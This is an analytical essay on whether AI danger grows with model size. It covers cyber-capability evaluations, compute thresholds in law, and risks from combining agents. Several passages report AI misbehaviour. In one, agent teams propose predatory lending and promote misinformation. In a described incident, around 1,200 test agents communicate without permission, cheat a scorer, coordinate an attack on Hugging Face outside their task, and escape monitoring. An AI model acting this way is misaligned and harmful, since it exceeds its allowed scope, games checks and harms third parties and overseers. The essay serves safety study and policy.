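5. Caution should therefore increase with the size of the model.

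The evidence already covered supports the claim that new abilities appear in larger models, provided the models compared had similar training. It gives little basis for predicting which abilities will appear.

### Ability, inclination and surprise

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best public measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, some dangerous abilities will come with the useful ones, and a developer can't avoid hacking ability just by leaving hacking out of the training.

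A model's ability causes harm only if someone, such as a criminal, uses it harmfully or the model does so without being asked. Tests like AISI's usually measure only what a model can do when told to attack.

A model's size is mainly evidence about its ability rather than its inclinations. Small models can have harmful inclinations too. Zhou and Rodolà's models, which had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, gave harmful answers after training on bad advice. A larger model's better understanding of people also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Toby Ord said that language models can often tell what people would consider wrong, but that it's still an open question whether this knowledge guides what they do.

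How dangerous a capability is also differs from how surprising it is. GPT-3's sudden skill at unscrambling words was surprising but harmless, while an ability to break into computer networks would be dangerous even if it had improved predictably for years.

A smoother graph doesn't remove an ability from the larger model, though it might give people more time to prepare. People sometimes miss this when they discuss the measurement dispute. CSET reports that after Schaeffer and colleagues' paper appeared, the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the 2022 paper on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

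### What a forecaster can extrapolate

Forecasters are best at predicting broad averages. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, and faster than it did before then. Scores on some individual benchmarks, however, have gone from almost zero to very high within months.

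The number of abilities that appear each year can be predictable even when the timing of each one is not. Suppose 100 abilities each appear suddenly at some point over ten years, with every year equally likely. On average, ten appear each year, and the number falls between 4 and 16 in about 97% of years. A forecaster can therefore predict the yearly total quite well, but can say only that any particular ability has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year. Epoch's index uses a more elaborate statistical method, but it benefits from the same averaging.

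A smooth index is useful for deciding how much to invest in safety testing overall, but a bank can't use it to predict when models will be able to break into its network. The index could also rise exactly as expected in a year when most of the new abilities were dangerous.

Direct forecasts of how models will perform on particular tests have had mixed success. CSET describes real-money competitions, run by Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their next forecasts, for 2023, were much more accurate.

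Some dangers are hard to measure, which makes them even harder to forecast. In an experiment at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with help from a language model and some without. The model didn't seem to help. CSET notes that it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run such trials. Repeating them on a series of small models to find a trend would be very expensive, and there is no obvious cheaper test on which scores would improve smoothly before the danger appeared.

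CSET points out that evaluations can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt may later bring out the ability. A small model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that the ability requires a larger model.

### Hacking skills that improved faster than expected

AISI had an unusually good measure of a dangerous ability and still underestimated how fast it would grow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would take to do each of a set of hacking tasks. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Every model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

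In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models from late 2024 onward. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Extending the trend six months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives roughly 27 minutes if the doubling time is 8 months, and roughly 40 if it is 4.7 months. By comparison, Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in April 2026, succeeded on every attempt at all six of the suite's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

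The size of the jump is uncertain because the models had nearly reached the top of the scale. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take at least eight, and AISI had few human timings for those. AISI also couldn't tell whether the two models' results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The earlier estimate of the doubling time didn't depend on one unusual model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

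AISI was surprised again later in the year by results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, recounts that AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year and that progress still outpaced them.

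Graded tests show a large but less absolute difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested both models on attacking real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. In separate tests of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

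The contrast resembles the one between exact-match scoring and partial credit, because a single failed step may end an attack on a network. This could plausibly explain part of the jump on Zero Energy, although the two organisations used different tasks. The all-or-nothing result is also more relevant to a company under attack.

Zero Energy doesn't show that these models can break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limitations:

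- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection but no security team responding to the attack.
- One of Windows' important protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help.

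These results are good evidence that dangerous abilities can arrive ahead of forecasts, but much weaker evidence that model size is the reason. The models' sizes are secret, so AISI's trend shows only how ability changed over time. AISI also tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, which became the first to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release.

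### How much a single model can hide

A model produces each token through operations on numbers that people can't easily interpret. If it can recognise a flaw in a program without writing out its reasoning, its answer may be the only visible sign of that ability.

A single model does need visible intermediate steps in long operations such as Zero Energy, the most worrying hacking test so far. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on that test took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. The model formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built its own tools, and it could only do this by issuing commands that a developer could record.

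Reading all those steps is the harder problem. An agent's token count includes text it processes more than once. But even if only a tenth of the 73.1 million tokens were new, they would come to about 5.5 million words, or nine weeks of full-time reading for one person. Software can search the record, and a suspicious command may stand out. But the written reasoning may not show why the model acted as it did, since models often leave out what influenced their answers.

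A 7-billion-parameter model also computes with numbers that nobody can easily read, so hidden computation isn't specific to large models. Size matters here if a larger model can do more before it has to produce any text, but each member of a team of small models would also have hidden computation.

### Building systems from bounded parts

If the danger lies in one powerful, general system, developers could try to get the same benefits without building one. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design computer chips. Together they could do almost anything people wanted, including developing new services, without any of them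 needing its own long-term goals.

Drexler's components are bounded but not necessarily small. He thought a service could far exceed human ability at its own task and still be safe to use. His proposal therefore supports avoiding a single general agent, but not measuring danger by size. His design would allow a very large model that only predicts protein shapes but exclude a small general-purpose agent with an open-ended goal.

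He also suggested having different systems check one another's work, and argued that developers could prevent them from colluding by giving them different training, information and tasks. This would be harder with today's leading models, which often make the same mistakes. Even without collusion, a checker could miss a problem for the same reason the first model did.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a related argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They considered agents that use a language model to reason but keep their goals, memories and plans as ordinary text, and argued that this design makes three familiar problems easier.

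Developers may reward the wrong thing when they train an agent. OpenAI once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points, and it learned to circle endlessly through the same targets instead of finishing the race. With a language agent, a developer can instead say in words that it should finish the race. An agent may also learn a goal that works in training but differs from the intended one, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think is less likely if the goal is a written sentence. People can also read a language agent's plan to find out what it is about to do.

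The argument was stronger in 2023, when developers mostly built agents by adding software to a finished chat model. Developers now also train models to reason and act by rewarding success, which brings back the problem of rewarding the wrong thing. The evidence on unreliable reasoning also makes it less likely that a written plan shows what an agent will do. Reading the plan is still useful because many harmful plans would be obvious, but it can't be the only protection.

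Another, older objection is that safer designs will lose to more capable ones. It goes back to a debate about "tool AI", systems that give information or advice but leave every action to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that such systems would be unstable in a competitive market, because an agent that can place trades itself will beat one that has to wait for a person to approve each trade. He also argued that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and where to use its computation.

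Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). The title refers to "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for the collection of services he described. Ngo doubted that separate services would stay competitive with a unified system, because ambitious work depends on broad understanding and long-term planning, which are hard to divide into bounded tasks. Running a company, for example, requires someone to understand how decisions in one department affect all the others.

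Cursor's later swarms don't quite match what either side described. They divided a large project into small assignments, as Drexler might have hoped, but used general-purpose models for both the planning and the programming. A general model told to write one file can still use its other abilities, which may include finding security flaws. To get the safety Drexler had in mind, a developer would have to limit what each component can do or access. Gwern's point about competition is strongest here, because such limits often make a component less useful.

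### Training compute as a warning sign

Several governments have adopted a version of the idea that caution should increase with a model's size. They measure size by training compute, since the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to ability.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. By the usual estimate, a dense model with 100 billion parameters passes this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

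The developer must notify the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and must assess risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. It can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

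These rules are in force, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The EU postponed many other parts of the AI Act that summer, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, kept their original timetable.

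California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 training operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to models above that threshold and counts later finetuning toward the total. Most of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

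Both thresholds are better understood as a way to decide which models to examine more closely, since neither is based on a known point at which models become dangerous. Every ability in Wei and colleagues' survey had appeared by 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

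Compute has advantages for that purpose. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is a single number that auditors can compare with records of the chips used, and it's harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. A high threshold also exempts small companies and most university researchers. And if nobody knows which dangerous ability will appear next, compute is useful because measuring it doesn't require guessing the ability.

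New abilities also tend to appear first in the most expensive models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models four to seven months later. Careful tests of the leading models could therefore give defenders a few months' warning before criminals can run similar models without safeguards. However, AISI compared open models with closed ones, which doesn't establish that the open models were smaller.

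More training compute doesn't guarantee more danger either. Ord says OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and that press reports described the company as disappointed with the results. OpenAI said at the time that GPT-4.5 wasn't a frontier model. Ord takes this as a sign that gains from the main phase of training had slowed, although he concedes that others were more impressed. A rule based on compute would have put GPT-4.5 among the models that needed the most attention.

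### What a threshold misses

Distillation can produce a model that has a dangerous ability but falls below the compute threshold. The EU has tried to close part of this gap. Developers must count the compute they use to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose if the original did. But the threshold for counting as general-purpose is much lower than the one for systemic risk.

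If a teacher model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of examples for a student with 30 billion parameters, generating the examples takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Training the student on them adds about 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about a fifth of the EU's threshold, unless a regulator also counts the compute that trained the teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, dealt with this problem more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

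A threshold in training compute also doesn't count the computation a user spends afterwards. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the hacking tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens and the same training compute, it completed half of those that take experts 10.5 hours. Lyptus estimates that this time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens lengthened it by as much as about ten months of progress.

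AISI found a similar effect in simulated network attacks. It allowed models up to 100 million tokens and concluded that performance would probably keep improving beyond that limit, especially for recent models. A model that looked safe when tested with a small token budget might not be safe when an attacker can pay for a larger one.

The cost of inference compute limits this objection, though. Ord estimates that if a developer uses inference to replace a tenfold increase in the main phase of training, each use of the model costs ten times as much. At that rate, if training would have produced a system that does human-level work for $1 an hour, replacing a 10,000-fold increase in training with inference would produce one that costs $10,000 an hour, and few people could afford to run many copies.

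High initial prices could make dangerous abilities easier to foresee, because a developer or government could pay to find out what a model can do years before it is cheap enough for wide use. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, added that an expensive system would have trouble running enough copies of itself to take over. Ord broadly agreed but stressed that the price would fall over time, so the warning period depends on how quickly that happens. This offers little reassurance about hacking, where prices are already low. The median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168.

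Combinations cause a different problem because the thresholds apply to each model separately. Suppose a company trains ten different specialist models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and connects them. The whole system took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nine times the EU's threshold, but none of its models exceeds that threshold. Running a thousand copies of one model adds nothing to its training compute. If connected models can do something that none of them can do alone, testing each one separately will miss it too.

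The Commission's power to designate models by their capabilities or impact partly answers all three objections. It lets regulators act on a distilled model that turns out to be dangerous, or on a modest one that becomes dangerous with enough inference. But someone has to find the dangerous capability first, and because the power applies to individual models, regulators would have to decide which model in a dangerous team to designate.

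## Risks that arise from combining models

Thresholds in training compute apply to one model at a time, which makes sense if a group of models is no more dangerous than its most dangerous member. That assumption might be wrong in three ways. The group might be more capable than its members, and so able to do harm that none of them could do alone. It might behave worse, doing things that each member would refuse to do or avoid. Or it might be harder to assess, because testing each member separately doesn't predict what the group will do.

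These claims need different evidence. The teams that solved the game LP85 were more capable than their members, but nothing suggests that they behaved worse. A group can also behave worse without gaining ability, by doing something that every member could do but would decline to do alone. Either change makes testing the models separately less informative. Groups are also hard to test because so many are possible. A developer with 20 different models could form 15,504 different teams of five, even before deciding which member does what.

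Bad behaviour can become more likely in a group even if the members never influence one another. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, independently of the others. At least one of 100 such agents will break the rule 63% of the time, by the formula for repeated sampling. A vote would usually discard that agent's answer, but a group that keeps the highest-scoring result will keep it whenever breaking the rule raises the score.

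### An AI consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that follow their developer's standards when working alone still follow them in a team. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models. The agents in each team had different roles, exchanged messages and shared a goal. In all 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethics.

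In ten of the tasks, a client asked a simulated consultancy for a business plan. The researchers based each scenario on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. One scenario, modeled on a lending discrimination case that Countrywide Financial settled for $335 million, had a bank as the client, and it wanted more profit from consumer loans. In the multi-agent version, the agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, and one of them wrote the final proposal from the others' emails. The single agent got a list of the same roles, with instructions to simulate the discussion before writing its own proposal.

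Seven language models from different providers then scored the proposals for business value and ethics. The business criteria, such as innovation and cost savings, came from consulting competitions. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, so "aligned" in this study means that a model follows its developer's standard.

The other two tasks were for a software team, and the researchers scored them by running the finished programs. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false articles tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics scores depended on how many false articles the first program recommended and how many sepsis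 cases the second missed.

The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Part of the ethics gap in the consultancy arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals score high on ethics. When Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale.

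People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each one. They had to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, and ignore cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed, but the difference is large and in the same direction as in the models' scores.

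The business scores are much weaker evidence that the teams were more capable. A single agent that refuses to plan predatory lending gets a low business score even if it knows how. The criteria also penalised proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. The researchers designed the software tasks so that no program could fully achieve both goals. Much of the consultancy teams' advantage may therefore have come from being more willing to do what the client asked.

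### How a team loses sight of the rules

A single agent given the bank's request refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. Its proposal scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed finding postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000 and selling residents loans designed to keep them refinancing. That proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Some of the team's agents raised ethical concerns, but the team responded only by planning paperwork to help the bank defend itself against regulators.

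Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why this happened, and found that dividing the work was one cause. A manager's instructions for each part of a task often left out limits that were obvious from the whole task, and an agent that only had to produce financial projections tended not to ask what they were for. Single agents saw the entire request and always discussed its ethics.

The news task shows how badly the parts of a team's work can contradict each other. In one run, a single agent wrote a program that marked down articles likely to be false. Of the 50 articles it recommended, 20% were misinformation, and together they got 2.7 million views. In a team's run, one agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. The team's recommendations were 88% misinformation and got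 4.1 million views. This may have been a mistake, since the code would have made sense in a tool that shows moderators the worst articles first. If so, the team behaved badly out of incompetence, and better coordination would have made it both more capable and better behaved.

The other cause was that agents who noticed a problem didn't correct the rest. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them, so the agent writing the final proposal heard mostly from those willing to go along. In the software team, reviewers usually ran the existing tests and approved the work. One approved a strategy that maximised misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Such a reviewer may be worse than none, because the other agents can leave the checking to it. The researchers report that simple forms of review didn't close the gap.

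### Newer models and other developers

The gap between single agents and teams depended heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, single agents and teams both recommended less misinformation than before, but the gap did not shrink. In two consultancy scenarios, about a car factory and an election, a few Opus 4.5 teams also produced proposals with very low ethics scores, which the averages do not show.

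Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap too, but OpenAI's models didn't. Single GPT-4.1 agents scored about as badly on ethics as teams did. GPT-5 Mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails, so their teams were worse at business than single agents.

The design of the team mattered less. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command, and most of these differences had little effect on the scores. However, telling even a few agents to ignore ethics lowered a team's ethics score, without a matching gain in business value. The small effect of most design differences is somewhat encouraging for testing, because a modest sample of team designs might be enough to reveal a problem with a particular model.

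Combining models can worsen their behaviour, but doesn't always. A developer who tested only single agents would have been badly wrong about Opus 4.1 and roughly right about Opus 4.5 on most of the tasks, with no way of knowing which model they had misjudged. All of these teams were cooperating on an ordinary job for a client. Shen and colleagues cite a paper on people who do set out to cause harm, *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which found that models judged safe individually enabled more misuse together.

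### General intelligence as a patchwork

A much more ambitious claim is that combining models could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task that people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this "patchwork AGI". Drexler had proposed building AI out of bounded services on purpose, but these researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are mainly worried about a network that becomes generally intelligent without anyone planning it. Their argument has five main premises:

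1. Agents have uneven skills, and no single one can do everything people can.
2. Different agents are good at different things, so a network that sends each task to the right agent can do more than any of its members.
3. Specialised agents are cheaper than one extremely capable model, so companies will use large numbers of them.
4. Shared communication standards will let these agents find one another and exchange work.
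5. The network could become generally capable without anyone noticing.

Tomašev and colleagues support the claim about uneven skills by pointing out that most models couldn't complete programming tasks that take people more than three hours, but that is already out of date. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A model that can do long programming tasks may still be poor at other things. But the faster individual models improve, the less a network can add, and the first AGI might be a single model after all.

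Their example of complementary skills is a financial report. A coordinating agent has one agent search for news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third run calculations, and then writes the report. They say the group has an ability that none of its members has. But the agents may differ only in their tools, and one model with all the tools could probably write the report alone. A better example would be a group of models with different training, including some like the small network that learned a rare task because its developer trained it on nothing else. Today's leading models are less promising members because they tend to get the same questions wrong, so a group of them could still lack the abilities that each one lacks.

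The economic premise is plausible, since companies already choose cheaper models when they're good enough. That makes a large network of cheap agents likely, but it doesn't mean the network could do anything harder than its members can. The best results from teams so far have come from strong models, and the gains from adding agents usually shrink quickly. Cursor used cheap models as workers, but it relied on a frontier model to plan their work.

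A very large model counts as "not generally intelligent", and so can belong to the patchwork, if there are some ordinary tasks it can't do. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if every important member is a large model. In that case it would be consistent with the premise that combining *small* models doesn't produce a large model's abilities, but the danger still wouldn't lie mainly in single models.

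Two communication standards already exist. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent connects them to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. However, a standard only delivers messages, and agents still have to use them well. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, many models tended to follow the majority even when they had no reason to. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that if agents remain expensive to set up, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will take longer to emerge.

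The last premise matters most for safety. A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release before which someone could test it. Its abilities could build up slowly as agents join, or jump when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. Its agents might even hire people for narrow jobs the agents can't do, such as physical work, while still setting the goals themselves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily, and for groups that routinely complete tasks none of their members can, across a wide range of subjects. LP85 is one such task, but a single puzzle game is far from a wide range of subjects.

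They also propose keeping networks of agents in controlled environments, without access to the open internet, where people check any action that would affect the outside world. This could contain an unexpected ability, provided that the agents do not get out of those environments.

### A theory of sudden coordination

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which a loose network of agents could organise itself, with roles appearing suddenly once communication is good enough. The paper is purely theoretical, consisting of equations and computer simulations, with no data from real language-model agents.

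In the model, agents meet in pairs and each one chooses either to go or to defer, like two drivers at a narrow bridge. The table gives an agent's payoff:

| | The other agent goes | The other agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −1 | 6 |
| **Defer** | 2 | 3 |

If one agent goes and the other defers, they average 4 points. If neither can predict what the other will do, the stable outcome is that both choose at random and average 2.5. Taking different roles therefore gains them an average of 1.5 points per agent, but they need some way to tell whose turn it is to go.

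They get it from their history. Each agent carries a record of its past choices, which other agents can see imperfectly, and the agent whose record leans further towards going is the one that goes. This adds to the record, so a small difference between two agents can grow into a pair of settled roles. But records also fade with time. Near the starting point, where all agents are alike, a small difference *ω* changes at the rate

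d*ω*/d*t* = −*γ*(1 − *Λ*)*ω*,

where *γ* is the rate at which records fade. *Λ*, the loop gain, is a product of several factors: how long records last, how well agents interpret them, how clearly agents can see them, and how strongly the situation calls for roles. When *Λ* is below 1, differences die out. When it is above 1, they grow and the roles sustain themselves.

Since *Λ* is a product, improving any one factor can be enough to make the agents organise themselves. Suppose *Λ* starts at 0.8, and the company that runs the network removes a third of the noise in what agents see of one another. Clarity improves by a factor of 1.5, so *Λ* rises to 1.2 and the agents begin to organise themselves. The individual agents haven't changed, so testing each one alone would give the same result as before.

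Someone who could see all the agents' records might get a warning, because the records become more varied as *Λ* approaches 1. Their variance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *Λ*), reaching 5 times its baseline when *Λ* is 0.8, 10 times at 0.9 and 20 times at 0.95. But if many kinds of role have the same threshold, they all appear at once, with no early ones to learn from. Puelma Touzel also points out that the company running the network controls access to the records and has little incentive to share them.

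The theory gives some support to people who worry more about large models. Below a level of ability that the paper calls a cognitive floor, agents can't sustain roles however well someone organises them. Slightly better agents might sustain a programmer and a reviewer but not a whole organisation. However, in the paper's formula the floor falls when agents can see one another's records more clearly, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed model size.

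The largest gap in the argument is that the game rewards agents for taking complementary roles, but nothing in it corresponds to solving a problem that none of them could solve alone. The model also assumes that agents present their records honestly. Puelma Touzel warns that language models depart from rational play in ways that theories like this one don't capture. A good test would be to gradually improve communication among real agents, without changing the agents, and see whether the group's performance suddenly rises.

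### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The most serious known case of agents organising themselves occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

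Two accounts appeared on the same day in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that staff of METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. The outside investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Many of their counts are therefore estimates.

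The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. Design faults made some of the ExploitGym tasks impossible, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were from a group that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Agents working on these tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain, so the effort couldn't have improved their scores.

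A division of labour developed within days. Some agents looked for weaknesses in software, some searched for login details, and others coordinated. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that coordinator. The agents also developed shared signals to tell one another to wait or stop.

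Some agents became recruiters. They looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information.

OpenAI quotes a complaint that one set of agents kept blocking another's work and ignored requests to pause. Agents also clashed over shared equipment. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

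### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even given a very long time. The best evidence is the experiments that ended an agent's own run. A group can use what it learns from such an experiment, but a lone agent can't, however skilled it is, so this is system-level emergence in a fairly strict sense.

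The evidence for the other milestones is weaker. The investigators say they would need further experiments to know how difficult these were, and the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Nobody has compared the group with the same number of isolated agents using the same amount of compute, so it is unknown how much communication added.

The sequence of events suggests that sharing discoveries was important. A single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. After another agent repeated the attack and posted the result, hundreds stopped their other work and started from that point. A different agent then achieved deeper access. This is close to Park and colleagues' model of how teams pass on progress, but individual agents made the technical breakthroughs. The group supplied more searchers, spread each discovery and let agents pool compute from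 separate runs, but it still needed members that could find serious security flaws.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy when it worked alone, but this does not show that such models need a group for a complicated attack. A different model drove the attack on Hugging Face, whose network may also have been easier to enter.

The bad behaviour also came partly from the model and partly from the group. OpenAI identifies four tendencies behind the incident:

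- cheating to get a higher score
- persisting with tasks that seem impossible
- communicating without permission
- adopting goals from other agents

A single agent can show the first two. OpenAI found that the model cheated in increasingly complex ways during training, and that training sometimes rewarded it for this. The other two require more than one agent, but OpenAI thinks the model started communicating without permission because its training included tasks on which agents were supposed to work together. If so, each agent already had the tendency that led them to form a group.

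The group changed how its members behaved. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although agents had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that noted it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, too, objections from individual agents did little to change the plan. Understanding AI raises the related worry that agents trained to cooperate might also cooperate with hostile agents they meet on the internet, and so act against their own users.

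The incident also shows a risk of testing models one at a time, as OpenAI was trying to do. The results describe a single agent only if the agents are separate. An internal team had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what the messages meant. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July, after the attack was over. Closer monitoring of single agents might have exposed the group earlier, since their transcripts recorded much of their communication, but it would have been harder to tell from one transcript that hundreds of other agents were doing the same thing.

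Differences in training and the very large amount of reasoning that the most active agents did are more likely than size to explain why one model played the leading part. OpenAI says that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part but did much less. A rule based only on scale would have treated the two models alike.

Both were frontier models, so the incident is evidence about many copies of large models but not about what small models could do together. The closest evidence on small models is Wang and colleagues' browser task, on which teams of small agents did much worse than a stronger model.
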